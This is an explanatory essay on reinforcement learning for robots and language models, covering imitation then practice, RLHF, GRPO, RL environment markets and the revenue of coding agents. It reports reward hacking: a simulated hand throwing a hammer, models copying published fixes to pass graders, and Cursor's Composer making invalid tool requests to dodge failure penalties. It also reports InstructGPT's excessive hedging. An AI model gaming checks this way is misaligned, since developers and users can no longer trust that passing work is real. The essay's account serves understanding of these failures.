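*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists obstacles for RL in general, and a robot that handles objects faces nearly all of them. Time on the robot is expensive, sensors and motors respond late, the joints have strict limits, and the robot can't see everything it touches. Walking robots face many of the same obstacles, but a robot crossing mud only has to stay upright and keep moving, so a crude simulation of the ground may be good enough. A robot folding a shirt has to get the cloth into a particular shape, and it will learn the wrong movements if the simulator bends the cloth wrongly.

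Tasks and rewards also vary more for handling objects than for walking. The same reward for moving at the requested speed works on grass, stairs and concrete, but folding a shirt and making espresso need separate definitions of success. Irpan heard a researcher describe training a simulated hand to hammer in a nail. The hand first punched the nail in without the hammer. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

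Boston Dynamics taught Atlas many handling tasks by imitation instead. Operators wearing virtual-reality headsets guide the robot through a task, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* reports that a single network, given instructions in words, could tie a rope, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10 kg car tyre. Engineers no longer had to program each new task. They still relied on their classical control work, because the operators' commands passed through Atlas's model predictive controller, according to The Robot Report.

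Imitation has its own weaknesses. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, explains that most robots trained this way depend on cameras, touch things mainly with their fingertips and handle only light objects. In 2026 their team used RL to teach Atlas to carry a small fridge, which a robot has to hold against its body and can weigh only by feel. The engineers began with an animation of the lift. They rewarded the simulated robot for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge steady while random pushes disturbed the robot and the fridge. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours while the engineers varied the fridge's weight and position and the grip of the floor. Training covered loads of 23 to 32 kg, but the real robot carried more than 45 kg, with loose objects shifting inside the fridge.

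The new Atlas also suits RL better than earlier versions did. Its body uses only two types of motor, both easy to simulate accurately, so a movement that looks good in simulation generally works on the robot. Boston Dynamics had several reasons for this design, including cost. But robot makers can't redesign their customers' belongings to make them easier to simulate, and a shirt is much harder to simulate than a fridge.

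### Practice after imitation

One alternative is for the robot to practise in the real world. That would be hopeless for a robot that started with random movements, but one that has learned by imitation already succeeds some of the time. *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, compares the company's method to learning to assemble boxes from a teacher who shows you how, corrects your mistakes and then leaves you to practise.

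The technical paper, *π*0.6* by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), describes how the company trained its robots. The company first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular task. A robot then attempted the task by itself. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert took over to correct a mistake. The reward was −1 for every step, with a large penalty for failing, so the robot scored best by completing the task quickly.

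A second network learned to predict the value V of each moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still to go. The software used it to calculate the advantage of each action:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt, and 20 steps later it predicts 60. The advantage is −20 − 60 + 100 = 20, so the robot did better than predicted. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 110, the advantage would be −20 − 110 + 100 = −30. The software marked each action as good or bad by whether its advantage passed a threshold, and marked all the experts' corrections as good. The company then retrained the model to predict the recorded actions given those marks. When the robot is working, the model always receives the "good" mark.

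This last stage is close to supervised learning and can use every kind of record, including failures, which is probably part of its appeal. A standard RL algorithm trained on the same data hardly improved on the model that had not practised.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in one run and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For simpler laundry, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold T-shirts with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where it usually failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

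A few hundred attempts is tiny compared with the number needed for Atari or Dota 2, mostly because imitation gave the robots a head start. But they still needed people to judge the results, step in and reset the scene after each attempt. Amin and colleagues consider success rates above 90% good enough for practical use. In a factory, however, a 90% success rate would leave one box in ten for a person to handle, and whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of that person's labour and the robot's speed.

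### Which robots have paying customers

By late 2026, the robots in regular paid use were mostly ones that walk around and look at things.

| Robot | What RL does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Helps to control its steps | On sale and in daily use for inspections |
| ANYmal | Trains its walking controller | On sale, with about 200 in use |
| Atlas | Trains whole-body movements, alongside imitation | In training, with factory work planned from 2028 |
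| Physical Intelligence's practised model | Improves on imitation | Trials in homes and on factory tasks |

The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that the chip maker GlobalFoundries has used Spot at its Vermont factory for over four years, so it began before the robot had RL. Two more Spots at its Singapore factory made over 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026, with 99% of missions successful. GlobalFoundries now plans to more than double its robot inspections. This is strong evidence of demand, because an outside customer with years of experience is buying more. ANYmal's customers include the oil company BP and the Finnish steel maker Outokumpu.

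Atlas is at a much earlier stage. Boston Dynamics began making the product version in January 2026 and committed all of that year's robots to Google DeepMind and to a training centre at the carmaker Hyundai's plant in Georgia (Boston Dynamics, 2026). In September, Atlas was practising there, sorting car parts into the order in which the assembly line uses them (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 of the robots over the next few years. They are due to start regular work in 2028, sorting parts, and to take on assembly as well by 2030 (IT之家, 2026, *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂*). GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas in early 2027.

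Hyundai's order is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests, because Hyundai now owns all of Boston Dynamics, as Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On* (2026) reports. Like Google with its data centres, Hyundai is buying from itself. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports the company's estimate that most customers will recover the cost within two years, but no outside customer has yet been able to check this.

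Physical Intelligence's models do work for paying customers through partner companies. Physical Intelligence quotes one partner that uses them to pack orders and reports that each new version has been faster and more reliable. The versions in the published comparison learned by supervised training, without the RL practice. The partner also keeps a remote team to step in when the robots need help.

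## Training language models

Physical Intelligence's robots learned by imitation first and practised afterwards. Developers of language models had already followed this order for years. Practice costs them much less because a bad answer doesn't damage equipment, and nobody has to reset the task before the next attempt, as when a robot practises folding a shirt.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories.

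### Rewards from human comparisons

Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Researchers first turned such comparisons into a reward for simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into a product called InstructGPT.

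Training began with imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers settles 36 comparisons at once. From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores have to predict the contractors' choices by the formula

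P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives an 88% chance that a contractor prefers A. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward could never be very precise.

RL came last. The language model answered prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which had also trained OpenAI Five, made high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can give absurdly high scores to strange answers unlike any that people have ranked. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

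reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the supervised model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 3. If π is 100 times as likely as π₀ to give this answer, the penalty is 0.46 and the reward is 2.54. For a bizarre answer with the same score that π is 10²⁰ times as likely as π₀ to give, the penalty is 4.6 and the reward falls to −1.6.

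The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. Imitation accounts for part of this improvement, but they also preferred the RL version to the one trained only by imitation nearly three times in four.

InstructGPT also learned some bad habits from the reward, such as hedging too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and RL has been part of mass-market products ever since.

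### A dispute over the name

Some researchers deny that this is RL in the classical sense. Ouyang and colleagues themselves call their set-up a "bandit environment". The model receives one prompt, gives one answer and collects one reward, much like a program that picks a headline for a news reader. Its answer doesn't affect the prompts that follow. The reward comes from a network that imitates human opinion, and the penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model. A comparison also carries far less information than an answer written out by a contractor. On this view, the method is supervised learning with cheap labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, makes the view more plausible because it trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or newly generated answers.

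The main reason to call this training RL is the algorithm. PPO refines REINFORCE, which YouTube has used to recommend videos. An answer of 500 tokens can also count as a series of 500 actions with a reward at the end, since each token limits what can sensibly come next. The model also has to try answers and find out how good they were.

Under the broad definition of RL, the last stage of InstructGPT's training counts as RL, but DPO does not. For the argument about agents, this label matters less than how the product was used. The original ChatGPT wrote answers for a person to read, so its popularity showed that RL could make a better tool, but was not evidence of whether buyers wanted agents.

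### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks a reward model is unnecessary because software can check the answer. OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with such verifiable rewards, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own model in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied RL to a pretrained model without a supervised stage first. The model received one reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed a set of tests, and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check.

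DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes several attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. The score of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a more recent training recipe, uses eight. If two of the eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores.

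| Right attempts out of 8 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The method reinforces a rare success on a hard problem more strongly than a routine one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method is crude because a wrong turn in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. But it takes less compute than PPO, which needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how each attempt will turn out. That prediction is hard to make halfway through a long piece of reasoning that the model may later revise.

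R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers had not shown it how to reason, but it learned to go back over its work. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero was not fit to be a product because its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied RL. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them. Then it applied RL again, using reward models for helpfulness and safety as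 well as the automatic checks. Verifiable rewards had already made R1-Zero good at mathematics, and R1's score on the AIME, 79.8%, was hardly better. The supervised examples and reward models made the model more pleasant to use, and its score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the quality of answers to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

### A model that sometimes succeeds

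An untrained network that chooses at random among 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a particular ten-token answer. Those odds are far worse than in the 20-step task with a single reward at the end, which was already hopeless. A pretrained model has much better odds. DeepSeek notes that its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions, and RL could reinforce the best of them.

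If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 22% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 64 | 86% |
| 128 | 98% |

GRPO can learn from a single success by comparing it with the failures. Training then raises the success rate, which makes the next success easier to find. If 10% of attempts succeed, a group of eight will include at least one success 57% of the time. Designers don't need to reward partial progress, so they avoid most of the tuning that frustrated Irpan.

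When a task is too hard for the base model, developers can first train it to imitate successful examples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* does this for trip planning, more than ten years after Kumaran and Hassabis imagined an app that would plan a backpacking holiday. Small models first learned from 1,198 successful plans by a stronger model. They then practised on about 1,000 invented requests of mixed difficulty, and could call on outside software up to 60 times per attempt. Another language model converted each plan into a standard form, and software then set the reward by checking whether the plan made sense and met the traveller's requirements. These checks are good enough for training, although a plan that passes them all can still be dull.

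### The market for practice tasks

Such a set-up, called an RL environment, consists of the situation the model acts in, the actions it can take, the tasks and an automatic grader. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people who build environments or work at AI laboratories. One typical environment is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs tests to see if the model has fixed it. Another is a copy of the rental site Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

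| What the laboratory buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex coding task | up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive rights. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a laboratory also spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste more money on computing than the task itself cost. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

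These are large sums, but the economics are much better than they were for BCOOLER, which needed new engineering for every cooling plant. A laboratory pays for a task once, and everyone who uses the model benefits. If it bought 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and spent $2,400 on computing for each, the bill would be $34 million, or $3.40 per user for a model with 10 million users.

Laboratories can also produce coding tasks automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public collection called SWE-rebench, whose makers started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to open-source software. They kept a change only if, among other conditions, at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, about one in twenty of the original changes.

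Office work is harder to turn into practice tasks, because laboratories usually have to train models on copies of the real software. This brings back the gap between simulation and reality that troubled robot makers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to throw together buggy websites that are useless for training.

Buyers also care about difficulty. Several wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model ever solves may be impossible. One interviewee saw some value in including tasks the model never solves, because it may be able to learn them later in training. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

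### Why buyers fear reward hacking

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. A model might hack the reward by searching for a published solution, or by copying the real programmer's fix from a software project's later history. Suppose that seven of eight attempts to repair a bug are honest but fail, while the eighth copies the fix and passes. GRPO gives the copied fix a score of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. The laboratory will then have paid for computing that trained the next version of the model to copy more often.

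One seller said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader safe against reward hacking. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though preventing it remained a top priority. A grader can also be sound but incomplete, because many programs pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others.

Learned rewards are even easier to exploit. When DeepSeek trained a model using its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. It had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on supervised examples and a short period of RL for those. As a result, RL on language models advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy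 to check.

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) that intelligence need not come with agency. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no goals. Similarly, a person can use the intelligence of a pretrained model, and so can an agent built on top of it. In the discussion below the essay, Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind such a system went into predicting text, with RL and other adaptations a light addition. He reasoned that developers could not run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. He expected agents to be useful, and thought that tools and agents would specialise more than compete.

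RL's share of computing is easy to check for a few models. InstructGPT's RL stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. R1-Zero's RL stage took 101,000 hours on graphics processors, compared with 2,664,000 for pretraining its base model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Kourabi and Patel's estimates for Google and for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, cover everything after pretraining, not only RL. The figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart xAI showed at the model's launch.

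| Model | Later training as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | probably under 5% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% |
| Qwen models (January 2026) | about 5% |

Barak's 99.9% was thus too high even for InstructGPT, where the figure was about 98%, and by mid-2025 it was badly wrong for at least one leading model. OpenAI was also increasing its RL compute, and used over ten times as much on o3 as on o1, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

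But computing time is a poor measure of what each stage contributes. RL added less than 4% to R1-Zero's computing time and multiplied its AIME score by five. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, while R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts each produced one overall score, or one for every 2.8 million tokens of text. A model could hardly learn much history or chemistry from so few scores, but it could learn to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports results consistent with this explanation. The model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests after DeepSeek increased the computing budget, but it had less knowledge of the world than the leading American models, which DeepSeek attributes to less total training compute.

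Barak's broader point is therefore more defensible than his number. But it gives little reason to think that agents won't displace tools. If most of the intelligence comes from prediction, a company with a good predictor can turn it into an agent at little extra cost. One person who replied to Barak in 2023 made this objection and added that competition would push companies to build such agents.

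### New abilities or better aim

R1-Zero's gains could mean that RL taught the model new ways to solve problems, or that it made the model choose good methods it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

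Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises its success on A to 90%, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that B requires, so it no longer solves B. With one attempt per problem, the RL model has an average success rate of 45%, compared with 6% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model still solves only A.

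Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. The six RL algorithms they compared gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns by supervised training from a stronger model's answers, did add new abilities.

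The base models' correct answers don't seem to come from guessing alone. Guessing could succeed often on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In five of the six clear AIME cases, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a random program won't pass a set of tests.

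A better objection is that the result may not extend to larger training runs. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small open models, and suggested that longer training and practice over several rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. Khatri and colleagues later trained for much longer, but they measured average success, which cannot show whether a model solves problems it could not solve before.

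Whether RL teaches a model new methods or only makes it choose its existing ones more reliably matters less to buyers than it seems to. A customer usually wants the first answer to be right and has no way of picking the one good answer out of 256. Reliability matters even more for an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time. RL that only improved reliability this much would turn a useless agent into one that might be worth paying for. The agent also can't try 256 times if every attempt sends an email or changes a customer's records.

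### How far RL scales

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 hours of processor time to study how performance grows with the compute spent on RL. They found that success on a fixed set of problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the compute, A is the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model succeeds 40% of the time at C_mid. Ten times C_mid raises the success rate to 56%, and a hundred times C_mid raises it only to 59.6%.

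With stable methods, researchers could predict the second half of a long run from the first. This makes RL a much safer investment than it was when three of Irpan's ten runs could fail because of the random seed. It also lets a laboratory foresee diminishing returns.

OpenAI's charts also show a larger gain from longer thinking than from more RL. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for a hundred times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Early increases in RL added little to the cost of training because RL started from such a small base. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training bill by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In late 2025 it was reasonable to conclude that the cheap gains from RL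 were nearly over and that further progress would depend on longer thinking, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

This conclusion assumes that the method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues found that different methods had different ceilings. In one experiment, making the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precise was alone enough to raise the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so better pretraining makes RL more productive. *DeepSearch* (2025) likewise found that training for longer brought very small gains, but that adding Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that had beaten DQN at Atari, made learning more efficient.

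The strongest evidence that RL matters in commercial models comes from OpenAI's models. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all its gains came from RL and other training done after the base model was complete. They are outside analysts, and their account does not separate the effect of RL from that of supervised training on new examples. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from more pretraining over the same period. By January 2026, they say, OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining and could again improve its models through both pretraining and later training at once.

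## Selling coding and office agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors now sell RL-trained language models as agents that write software, prepare reports and, most recently, run errands for consumers. Programming came first, partly because software tests can check an agent's work automatically, both during training and when customers use it. By late 2026 these agents had tens of millions of users and brought in billions of dollars a quarter, but their sellers rarely report that revenue separately.

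### What buyers pay for

The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier. This covers everything Anthropic sells, including chat subscriptions, agents, and access to models that other companies build into their own products.

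Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went on general sale in May 2025. By February 2026 its annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) was above $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The data firm TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code had reached $15.1 billion by 10 August, as DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports. 虎嗅网's article of the same title (2026) puts the company's total at about $65 billion at the end of July. On these estimates, Claude Code's share of revenue rose from 18% to between 22% and 23%.

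Agents of all kinds probably account for a much larger share of revenue. Most of the remaining revenue comes from selling access to models, and some customers use that access to run their own agents. One is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its purchases once made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. But some people use Claude Code only to ask questions, so not all of its revenue comes from agent work.

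Anthropic charges many customers by how much they use its models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage charges made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of the revenue came from customers with no long-term commitment. These customers pay far more for an afternoon of an agent's work than for the answer to a single question. Because they can stop as soon as the work disappoints, their continued spending is better evidence of demand than a three-year software contract would be.

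Office agents came later and earn less per user. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which reads files and operates other programs on a user's computer, as a preview in January 2026. The company told investors that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. But *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers spend on average less than $75 a month on Claude for each employee who doesn't write code. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so that users can move from a question to a long task in one conversation. Combining the two will make it even harder to tell what users are paying for.

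OpenAI publishes user numbers instead. Its agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them did office work other than software development, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and by October the two agents together had over 40 million weekly users (新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026)). But in late September the agents had only 35 million weekly users, about 3% as many as ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12億，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

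Agents are more popular at work than these totals suggest. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) summarises a comparison of Codex with ChatGPT by OpenAI and three American universities. At organisations outside OpenAI, the share of active users who used Codex rose from almost zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. Measured in tokens, Codex produced 63% of the two products' output for organisations, but only 16.5% of their output for individuals. Token counts favour agents, because an agent repairing a program writes far more than a chatbot answering a question.

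Among OpenAI's own staff, Codex's share of the text was 99.8%. OpenAI presents its staff as a preview of what other people will do once cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. But these employees are unusually skilled at using AI and work for the company that makes the product, so a hospital or a law firm may end up with a much lower share.

Consumer agents are newer still. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and in December opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, attracted over 10 million people in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*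 (2026).

| Product | Recent figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic products | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Chat, agents and access to models |
| Claude Code | About $15 billion a year in August | An outside estimate for one coding agent |
| Cursor | $2.7 billion a year in June | Code suggestions as well as an agent |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 40 million weekly users in October | Users, with no separate revenue |
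| Muse | Over 10 million accounts in October | People who set up an account, whether or not they still use it |

Agents can sell well without being worth what they cost to run. Cursor's gross margin has been negative, so serving its customers cost more than they paid. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has also combined fast-growing revenue with heavy spending. Some customers might return to cheaper tools if they had to pay the full cost. Anthropic is in a stronger position, with revenue in the first half of the year almost twice what it spent on computing and infrastructure. However, it made an operating loss of more than $500 million in the third quarter, when it had to buy extra computing at short notice.

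### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor is the best-documented example of an old idea in RL, a product that keeps learning from its users. Its first such system was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes the training. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time.

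A good system also has to know when to suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting. Cursor believes that an earlier product, GitHub Copilot, used a separate small model for this, which calculated a score from 11 facts about the situation and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to hold back, so it gave Tab a reward for each decision. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

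0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, because its expected reward is −0.15. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the two rewards. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's training algorithm belongs to the same family as YouTube's REINFORCE, but Cursor collects new records after every update instead of correcting old ones with importance weights. It sends the latest version of Tab to users, records which suggestions they accept and trains the next version on the results. The whole cycle takes one and a half to two hours. As at YouTube, a failed experiment takes up only a moment of a user's attention.

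The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250. The new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Users would accept about as many suggestions as before, while the number of unwanted ones would fall from 750 to about 537.

Tab is a tool because the programmer approves every edit. Its success, like that of YouTube's recommender, is therefore little evidence of whether buyers want agents.

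### Cursor's agent and its reward hacking

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in many places to carry out an instruction. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor built the second version from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued the pretraining with an emphasis on code, then applied RL on a large scale in simulated programming tasks that closely resembled real work in Cursor.

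Simulation works better for programming than for robots because a copy of a computer can behave almost exactly like the original, though the programmer is much harder to copy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the model, tests the new version for any serious decline, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may use several versions of Composer in one day.

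This is a much faster version of the cycle that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described for industrial systems. Cursor has far more data than a cooling plant, and it needs that data because an individual user's reaction is a noisy measure of quality. Training makes progress only when it averages reactions over very large batches.

Cursor tested an updated version of Composer 1.5 against the existing one on live users:

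| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, though larger than most that YouTube published for single changes to its recommender. Cursor reported the results itself and gave no margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they may overstate the improvement. A programmer may keep a faulty edit because they have not yet noticed the fault.

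Live training also gave Composer new ways to hack its reward. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a precise format. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid request. Suppose a success earned 1 point, a failure lost 1 point, and a hard task had a 30% chance of success. A valid attempt would have an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid request would avoid the penalty. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

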